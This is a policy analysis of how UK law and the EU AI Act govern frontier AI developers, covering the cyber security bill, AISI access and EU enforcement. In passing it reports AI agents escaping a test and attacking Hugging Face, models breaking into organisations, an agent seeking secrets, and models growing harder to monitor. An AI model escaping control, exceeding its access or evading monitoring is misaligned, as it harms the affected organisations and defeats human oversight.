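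Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. Such committees settle disagreements between departments, and their decisions bind the whole government. The committee could make a real difference, because disagreement about scope was one of the problems with the bill. But an AI bill would still need a slot in the legislative programme.

His order of events is close to the one MPs had warned against twelve days earlier, when the business committee supported an international agreement but insisted that pursuing it must not delay safeguards at home. Byrne welcomed the four principles, which he thought echoed his committee's report, and asked whether the companies would accept them. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister replies that some in the industry, worried by the pace of development, had told him intervention was needed.

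By convention the government answers a select committee's report within two months, so its formal reply to the business committee is due in mid-January 2027. In its reply to the human rights committee, published on 20 November, the government emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter. The Conservatives took a similar position in 2023.

The present session opened in May 2026 and sessions usually last about a year, so a bill in the next one would probably appear in mid-2027 and become law in 2028. If Burnham waited until the G20 summit in November 2027, he would have about twenty months before Parliament must dissolve in July 2029. That is enough time to pass a short bill that has already been drafted, but the schedule would be much tighter for a comprehensive bill that still has to go through consultation.

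### Ministers' reasons for waiting

Ministers have given several reasons for not legislating yet. The reason they have given most consistently is that regulators should control AI where people use it. Narayan took this position in February 2026, under Starmer. Lord Wood, a Foreign Office minister, repeated it under Burnham in a written parliamentary answer of 28 September, and added that the approach allowed "targeted action where required". The argument is strong for most AI, because a medical regulator, for example, knows much more about a diagnostic tool than a general AI regulator would. It is weaker for frontier models, because some dangers arise before anyone outside the company has used the model, for example if it escapes from a test.

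Burnham's preference for an international agreement is easier to defend. The business committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Common principles would spare these companies from having to follow different rules in every country. But the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States. Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If British legislation must wait for the G20, the United States can in practice delay it indefinitely.

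Burnham seems to have noticed part of this problem. He acknowledged that the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit before acting, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He has not explained what Britain would do in the meantime if the talks stalled.

He also pointed out that the cyber bill lets ministers add requirements later, but accepted that it does not fully address the wider problems of AI. The government can fairly say it is building expertise. The latest Budget set aside £500 million for work that includes testing frontier AI and AI-powered cyber defences, and the Associated Press puts the American testing body's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. But while this funding can build expertise, the problem in 2024 was a lack of access.

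### Which explanations for the delay fit the dates?

None of the usual explanations covers the whole period. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were holding the bill back to align with the Trump administration, because they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Other events that month fit this account. On 11 February Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Three days later, in Munich, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, as Professional Security Magazine reported.

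But the bill had already missed its Christmas target when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. His election in November may have made ministers hesitate, but the lack of firm proposals suggests they simply weren't ready. By late 2026, Burnham was openly calling for guardrails that Trump had ridiculed, so he was not avoiding every disagreement with Washington. He may still have been avoiding a law that bound American companies, though no public evidence settles this. Such a law would challenge Washington much more directly than a proposal at the G20.

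The early dates better support the growth agenda as an explanation. The government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration. On 29 January Kyle sent the chair of the science committee a copy of the *International AI Safety Report* with a letter. Kyle (2025) opened the letter with the government's plan to "accelerate growth" and presented safety work as having prepared the way for it. But wanting growth doesn't by itself rule out a bill, since Labour had campaigned on growth and AI regulation together.

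Some MPs think economic growth is a reason to regulate AI. In a Commons debate in December 2025, one MP who had worked for Ofcom, the communications regulator, said that governments had left the internet alone to support innovation, and that large consolidated companies had largely taken it over, according to Westminster Brief. The business committee argues that people will adopt AI faster if they trust it, and notes that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That estimate does not measure how much of the gain depends on regulation.

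Widening the bill was probably the main reason it stalled between June 2025 and May 2026. It turned a small, late bill into a large one that needed a settlement between the technology and creative industries, and ministers never opened the public consultation that such a bill would require. Copyright was the main addition, so the widening and copyright are largely the same explanation. Neither explains the first delay, which came before copyright was part of the plan. Ministers could have passed the testing duty on its own and left copyright for later. Their choice to widen the bill instead suggests that testing was no longer urgent to them.

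Changes of minister explain the bill's fate at most partly. Kyle, who had promised compulsory testing in opposition, held the job from July 2024 until September 2025, and the short bill stalled and then grew during that time. His departure may have hurt the comprehensive bill, which he had proposed only three months earlier. Burnham became prime minister too late to explain that bill's absence from the King's Speech in May 2026, and the work on compulsory testing had lapsed before he arrived. Narayan has handled AI policy under both prime ministers since September 2025.

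Burnham's arrival may have unintentionally improved the prospects of a law. Tom Ough of UnHerd, whom The Week also quotes, thought that only the institute's letter and a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had got Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reported that Ben Lake, who had led a Commons debate on the risks on 19 November, renewed his call for international rules after the same attack. The government, which had promised a law in 2024 without a settled policy, was no longer promising one by December 2026, but it had four principles and a committee to develop them.

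## What can UK law require of frontier developers without an AI act?

Under British law, regulators can already fine a frontier developer for misusing personal data, and a cyber security bill at a late stage in Parliament may make some companies explain what went wrong after a serious incident with an AI agent. But no regulator can test a model before its release or block a release that looks too dangerous. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026) lists this gap among the MPs' and peers' findings. The cyber security bill is unlikely to give regulators these powers.

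### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill updates regulations from 2018 that require providers of essential services to protect the computer systems those services rely on. In a debate on the bill that Westminster Brief reproduces, a minister said the regulations cover energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, as well as some digital service providers. The minister defended this narrow scope, saying "We regulate only where we must".

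The bill would extend regulation to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and firms that control large amounts of electricity demand from smart appliances such as car chargers. These organisations would be legally required to manage risks to their systems, and a regulator would supervise them (Clifford Chance, 2025). The bill also includes a power to widen its scope later. It does not list AI developers as a category, though some could be covered in other ways.

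A developer that runs a large data centre in Britain would have to secure it like any other operator. A developer that sells online access to a model might also count as providing a "relevant digital service", a category that includes search engines. In July 2026, Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), she wanted to find out whether the existing wording included large language models and chatbots.

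The other route is designation as a critical supplier. Regulators could designate a company if disruption to its supplies would seriously affect the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* cites the government's examples, which are companies that provide diagnostics to the health service or chemicals to water companies. An AI developer might qualify if many hospitals relied on its model every day.

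All these routes lead to much the same duty to keep computer systems secure. A developer could comply fully and still release a model that helps people build weapons, because the duty does not limit what a model can do.

The bill has two advantages over a law aimed at developers. A hospital with better defences is safer from an AI-driven attack whoever built the model, even if it is an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. Britain can also enforce the duty without a foreign company's cooperation. Some peers wanted to extend this protection. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Birt thought the bill left out too much of the economy and proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend adding sectors as threats emerged. The government rejected a single regulator.

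### What the AI clause does

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October 2026, Narayan (2026) gave three examples of how ministers might strengthen the bill: getting near misses reported, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and ensuring that incidents are properly understood so that others can learn from them.

The amendment the government tabled a week later mainly addresses the last of these. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

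According to Miller's *Cyber security*, the clause applies when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by choosing its own steps, such as writing and running code. In ordinary English, people lose oversight of an agent when they can no longer see what it is doing, and lose control when they can no longer stop or redirect it. Both happened in July 2026, when agents escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But a criminal who sends an agent to break into a hospital still controls it, so the clause would probably not apply. The hospital would have to report the attack under the bill's ordinary rules if it was serious enough.

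Many cases are harder to classify. Miller, chief technology officer of the AI security company HelmGuard, objects that most companies have no idea what their agents are doing, and "you can't lose oversight you never had". When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah pressed the minister to name an incident that would fall under the clause, he said he might need to answer by letter. Ministers may have a good example, but his reply is a bad sign for companies trying to work out whether the clause applies to them.

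Published accounts of the clause also disagree about how far it reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models. Smith added that politicians could impose sanctions on companies that refused. Miller, who wrote after the Lords added the clause, described a much smaller power to gather information after an incident, and said companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all.

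Miller's account is probably more accurate. The government describes the amendment as a way to learn from incidents, whereas a general power to inspect and test would apply before anything had gone wrong. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report also supports Miller's account. The committee had said it would assess the bill's new protections, yet it still found that the UK lacked statutory powers for access to models. MPs would have had little reason to say so if ministers were about to gain the powers Smith describes. But this is not conclusive, because the committee may have been describing the law already in force.

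Smith could still be right that the bill reaches some foreign developers. The article argues that a developer could become a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model or built on an open-weight one. That is plausible for a hosted model that essential services depend on, but much less so for an open-weight model, because a power company that has downloaded one runs its own copy, which would keep working even if the developer's systems failed. A designated developer would have to secure its computer systems, but designation would not make safety testing compulsory.

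An investigation could also need information from a developer that is not a critical supplier. If an agent disabled a hospital's booking system, the hospital might have a log of the agent's actions and the instructions staff gave it, while the developer might have test results showing whether the model had behaved this way before. Ministers would want both, but whether they could demand the developer's records probably depends on the secondary legislation. Until ministers write it, companies cannot be sure what to keep or hand over.

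The clause is also of little use until someone notices an incident. Miller reports that one of HelmGuard's own agents tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. The clause would not have applied because no incident followed, even though the attempt was a useful warning. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that it took months for anyone to detect and disclose an OpenAI agent's activity in Australia's Medicare portal. The problem they describe is real, though both men work for companies that could benefit from stricter monitoring rules.

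MPs had a chance to discuss a broader approach much earlier, in February 2026, when Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman, proposed that incident reports should state whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way not seen before in that sector. His amendment, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), expressly included failures whose effects someone had prevented. The government would have learned more about near misses, but the duty would have fallen on the organisations the bill regulates, which do not include most developers.

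The government proposed its own clause late in the bill's passage. Ministers introduced the bill in November 2025, and MPs were still debating new clauses on 16 June 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill then went to the Lords, where the government tabled the AI amendment on 19 October, at the last stage for substantial changes. MPs could therefore debate the clause only when the bill returned to them, which Smith complains left very little time for scrutiny. On 30 November the government still planned to pass the bill, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), so the clause was not yet law.

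### The AI Security Institute works by consent

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical specialists who test what the most advanced models can do and how well their safeguards work. It also tracks trends across models. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Such findings help ministers decide how urgently to act. AISI is also helping to plan how the government would respond if an AI agent caused serious harm.

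But AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. In his October statement, Narayan confirmed that AISI scientists were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after what Infosecurity Magazine described as a Trump administration block on testers outside the United States. He said ministers had been working with developers and the US government to "retain access", which they have to negotiate because no British law guarantees it.

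The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies two further problems with relying on consent. Developers do not have to tell AISI about incidents, and they do not have to act if AISI thinks a model is less safe than they do. Even if AISI had perfect access and told a developer that a safeguard was easy to bypass, the developer could still release the model.

Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments to the cyber bill to give AISI statutory powers. The committee's report, published about a month after the government's own amendment, still described access as voluntary. The prime minister has since offered AI companies AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street, but companies can decline it.

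### Data protection, online safety and competition law

Several other laws already apply to developers, but none of them was written to control dangerous capabilities.

Data protection law applies when a developer uses personal information, for instance by collecting web pages about real people to train a model. The developer needs a lawful reason to use the information and must respect people's rights over it. The Information Commissioner's Office can investigate, order a company to change its practices and impose large fines. According to Mondaq, it told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI posed complex problems for privacy, but that it did not consider them "insurmountable under the current legislation". That may be right about privacy, but data protection law does not help with a model that can write malicious code, because developers don't need personal information to make one.

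The Online Safety Act requires search engines and services where users share content to deal with illegal material and protect children. Some chatbots have these features, but MPs have questioned whether the act covers a person's private conversations with a chatbot. Ministers commissioned work to look for loopholes, according to a debate in Parallel Parliament. Even where the act applies, its duties concern the service people use and do not require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before supplying it to other companies.

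Under competition law, the Competition and Markets Authority can investigate mergers and set conduct rules for the most powerful digital companies. It might stop a developer from treating business customers unfairly, but it could not block a model's release because of what the model might do. Competition law could also make some safety measures harder. If rival developers agreed to delay new models, they would have to consider whether the agreement unlawfully restricted competition.

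The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused". The committee was particularly concerned that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and less able to identify risks. A bank, for example, might be liable for a fault that only the developer could have found.

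### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began taking evidence on 13 October 2026. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Its November report identified ten gaps in British safeguards. The table compares them with the cyber bill, using the narrower reading of the AI clause.

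| Gap | Effect of the bill | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | Leaves open | The bill concerns disruption to services and sets no limit on the risks of a model |
| 2. No statutory power to access models | Leaves open | The AI clause covers information after an incident, and AISI still needs consent |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Leaves open | Regulators oversee the security of systems, not a developer's claims about its model |
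| 4. Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Leaves open | A data centre operator must secure the site, whatever its customers train there |
| 5. No required safety evidence before release | Leaves open | No duty depends on the release of a model |
| 6. No mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses | Narrows | Regulated organisations must report serious attacks within 24 hours, but most developers are outside the bill and near misses remain voluntary |
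| 7. No power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment | Leaves open | The AI clause only gathers information |
| 8. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Leaves open | The bill has no rule on publishing a model's weights |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | Leaves open | Fines punish organisations without compensating the people harmed |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Leaves open | The bill's security duties do not protect a developer's staff when they speak out |

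The bill therefore closes none of the gaps and narrows only the one in incident reporting. If Smith's reading is right, it would also narrow the second and third gaps, because ministers could inspect companies and require tests. The improvement in incident reporting mostly concerns the organisations that suffer an attack. Before the amendment appeared, Polo, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, had warned Woollacott that reporting might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services, and not to AI companies.

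MPs had tried to address the seventh gap through the same bill. Computer Weekly reported that Alex Sobel proposed letting ministers shut down data centres and computer systems if AI posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. His amendment, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, presented this as a last resort. The power might contain a system running in Britain but would do little about one running on servers abroad. In November the committee still found that nobody had adequate powers to halt deployment.

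The committee wants a separate regulator to fill most of these gaps, with powers to stop training and releases that would go much further than anything in the cyber bill. According to SCL, the regulator's rules would require developers of "designated high-risk systems" to provide evidence for their safety claims, give independent evaluators meaningful access, and reassess a system if its capabilities, safeguards or use changed significantly.

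Unlike a fixed threshold for initial training compute, the duty to reassess would cover a developer's later improvements to a model. But developers would have less certainty than a numerical threshold could give them, because "high-risk" means little until someone decides which systems to designate.

The first of the ten gaps is also hard to fill, because a regulator cannot consistently block models for being too dangerous until ministers have decided how much danger is acceptable. Ministers might reasonably disagree about that for years, especially when the evidence for some risks is weak. They don't need to settle it before they require developers to give AISI access to models, report serious incidents or protect employees who raise concerns. Former employees told the committee that restrictive contracts and financial disincentives can discourage staff from speaking out, and Parliament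 could address those problems in the meantime.

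## How did the European Union come to regulate frontier models, and what does it require?

The European Union already has the kind of law that Britain promised in 2024. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and limit severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers and to take a model off the EU market, but so far it has only asked them questions. Neither the 2019 promise that led to the law nor the bill that the Commission proposed in 2021 mentioned frontier models.

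### The 100-day pledge

Von der Leyen's 2019 programme for the Commission presidency, *A Union that strives for more*, promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days, as Digital Watch's *EU Commission president announces legislation on ethical implications of AI* reported. Of the six questions that help to read a British pledge, only the one about the date had a clear answer here. The promise could have led to a law on facial recognition, a rule on who pays when AI causes harm, or little more than a statement of principles. Agence Europe's *Von der Leyen Commission's major projects* noted that the incoming commissioners' hearings had revealed little about the plan, and took this to confirm rumours that it would be "relatively hollow".

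The new Commission took office on 1 December 2019, according to EU Reporter's *A Union that strives for more*, so the 100 days ended on 9 March 2020. On 19 February it published a white paper that suggested compulsory requirements for high-risk uses of AI and asked for comments, and it received more than 1,200 responses. The bill followed on 21 April 2021, more than a year late. A researcher who grades pledges would probably still count this one as kept. The delay also had a benefit, because the Commission would have had to skip the consultation to write a bill in 100 days.

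### How general-purpose models entered the act

The 2021 proposal regulated AI mostly according to a system's intended purpose. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, set detailed requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and required that people be told when they were talking to a chatbot. Regulating by purpose works badly for a general-purpose model, which can both screen job applicants and write poems, and the proposal contained no rules for such models.

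National governments and the European Parliament added the rules over the next two and a half years. The first suggestion, drafted in November 2021 by Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, would have left most general-purpose systems outside the law. In December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments instead agreed to extend some of the high-risk requirements to these systems, with the Commission to work out the details. By June 2023 Parliament wanted specific duties for "foundation models", its term for much the same technology.

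France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, when the trilogues were almost over. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, and France and Germany had young AI companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. On 9 December, negotiators reached a compromise that set light duties for developers of all general-purpose models and heavier ones for developers of models above a compute threshold. The threshold had not appeared in the Commission's proposal or in the opening positions of Parliament and the Council. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the act came into force on 1 August.

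A developer who read the 2019 pledge, or even the 2021 bill, would therefore have had no reason to expect these rules. The British pledge was much more specific about frontier models but has produced no law. Timing probably explains part of the difference. The EU was already negotiating an AI bill when ChatGPT appeared, so legislators could amend it, whereas British ministers had to find time for a new one.

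### Which models the act covers

The duties fall on the "provider", usually the developer that puts a model on the EU market. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market.

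Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission included a compute threshold in its guidelines. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only a guide, and a model that just transcribes speech can fall outside the definition however much compute was used to train it.

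The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as risk that arises from the most powerful capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on a model. It may affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Nobody could apply this definition directly to a new model, so the act provides two ways to classify a model as having systemic risk, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* describes.

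The first route is for a model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which may happen while the model is still in training. The provider can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, such as test results far below those of the leading models. If the Commission is not convinced, the heavier duties apply.

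The second route is designation by the Commission, which can place a model in the category even if it falls below the threshold. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. It considers factors such as the number of users and the kinds of input the model can handle. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only for new reasons.

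This design combines the fixed and relative definitions of frontier AI. Developers get a number they can plan around, and the Commission can correct mistakes in both directions and change the number without a new act.

### What providers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* lists:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request;
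- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have refused to let others use their work for training;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers of open-weight models are exempt from the first two requirements if they also publish information on the model's architecture and use, and if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

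None of these duties limits what a model can do. They do offer one way to handle copyright, an issue that helped stall the British bill. EU legislators required developers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and left the question of payment to other laws.

Article 55 goes further. The first three of its four duties appear in RGPD's *Article 55*. A provider of a model with systemic risk must:

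1. evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks, whether they come from the model's development, release or use;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
4. protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyber-attacks.

A provider does not need permission to release a model. The article also sets no maximum level of risk. The lack of such a limit is the first of the ten gaps British MPs found in the UK's safeguards.

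### The Code of Practice

Much of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes its three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

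Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a provider an accepted way to show that it meets its legal duties. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission adds in its guidelines that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, because it knows less about how they work. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which may help signatories. The Code may not have this role for long, because once a harmonised European standard exists, providers that follow it will gain a presumption of compliance, which is stronger legal protection than the Code offers.

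The safety and security chapter turns Article 55 into a procedure. A signatory first writes a safety framework that states how much risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk. For each model, it must consider at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It tests the model, estimates the risks and adds safeguards, and it should go ahead only if the remaining risk is within its own limits. The signatory sends the AI Office the framework and a report on each model, and keeps monitoring the model after release.

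The company therefore still sets its own limits, as developers do in Britain, but in the EU a regulator can read and challenge the company's reasoning.

The Code also asks signatories to use independent evaluators, with exceptions such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described outside testing as an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation but does not specify who must do it, so a company that has not signed the Code would have some room to argue that its own staff are enough.

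The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, as Arab 48 reported in October 2026. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It objected to the rest, particularly the copyright provisions, and has to show by other means that it meets the duties those chapters cover. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published that August. All of these companies still have to obey the act if they offer their models in the EU.

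### Dates, powers and fines

The act took effect in stages, and an amending law, the AI Omnibus, changed some of the dates in July 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material (added by the Omnibus) |
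| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, or 12 months for AI in regulated products, but did not change the timetable for frontier models. The Commission's online version of the act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Article 53. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that enforcement against model providers began on the planned date. The frontier timetable probably stayed the same partly because model providers already had a code to follow, whereas the technical standards for high-risk systems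 were late.

The Commission can ask a provider for documents, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce risks and, if necessary, order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before these powers began, allows intrusive evaluations. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and the computers it runs on, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. When choosing outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

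In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. If there is a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It must first make at least a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the act, so it could not use this power just because a model looked dangerous. British MPs found that no UK regulator has a comparable power.

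Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

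Fines for breaking the new ban on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum fine for selling an app that undresses people in photographs is thus more than twice the maximum for neglecting the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

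### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Earlier in 2026 the AI Office had about 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That team is less than half the size of Britain's AI Security Institute. The AI Office can also call on the Scientific Panel, whose 60 members the Commission appointed in June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

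Its first formal step was to request information from more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

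Some requests were about safety, specifically how providers secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. Others went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq reports that 30 companies received this second kind of request, while other accounts give 30 as the total for both kinds.

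The safety questions followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's discovery that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Foo (2026). They also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

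The Commission's language then sharpened. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) noted that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. In October Virkkunen confirmed to the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

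On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked what the companies had changed in response and asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

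These questions were the latest formal step the Commission had made public by early December 2026. It had not announced an evaluation of any model, a finding that a provider had broken the rules, or a fine.

It may also face a legal obstacle. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the rules cover a model that escapes from a test. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts think the act does not apply to these incidents, while a Commission official believes it can apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market.

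The wording gives some support to both sides. Article 55 lists development among the sources of risk that a provider must reduce, which suggests that legislators meant to cover at least some risks before release. But the article applies only to general-purpose models, and the definition excludes a model that a company has so far used only for research or development. The Commission's case looks stronger if the escaped model was already on sale, because its provider then had duties regardless of how the model was being used at the time. If nobody outside the company had used the model, the exemption is a serious defence, and only the EU courts can settle how far it goes.

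### Too heavy or too weak?

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the act for two years. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules, and wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The Commission ruled out a pause within days. Virkkunen still opposed a delay in September, according to *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025), although the Commission was already considering one. The Commission proposed the Omnibus two months later.

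Companies therefore got a delay for high-risk uses, where their case was generally stronger, but not for frontier models. A small firm that sells recruitment software might struggle to meet detailed requirements before anyone has written the standards. The largest developers already test their models and publish safety frameworks, and Mistral signed the Code in the same month it asked for a pause.

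After the hacking incidents, companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic pushed for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Developers know the technology best, but regulators would presume that a company following a European standard complies with the law, so the companies that wrote the standard would largely decide how regulators judge them. Virkkunen told dpa that the industry's talk of human extinction might be partly marketing, and that a company should not put a system on the market if it considers the system very dangerous.

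Civil society groups made the opposite complaint when the Commission proposed the Omnibus as part of a wider package of changes to digital law. More than 100 organisations accused the Commission of rolling back fundamental rights. It replied that it was simplifying the rules without lowering protection, and that companies needed standards before they could comply. That is a reasonable defence of a short delay, but the delayed rules will not protect job applicants whom an automated system rejects before December 2027.

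More recent criticism is about enforcement. In November 2026 three research and advocacy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, to remove models from the market and issue fines. Virkkunen had told ECO earlier that month that the Commission always begins enforcement with requests for information and that investigations can follow. Three months of information requests is not unusually slow for a new regulator, especially when its powers over testing are in dispute.

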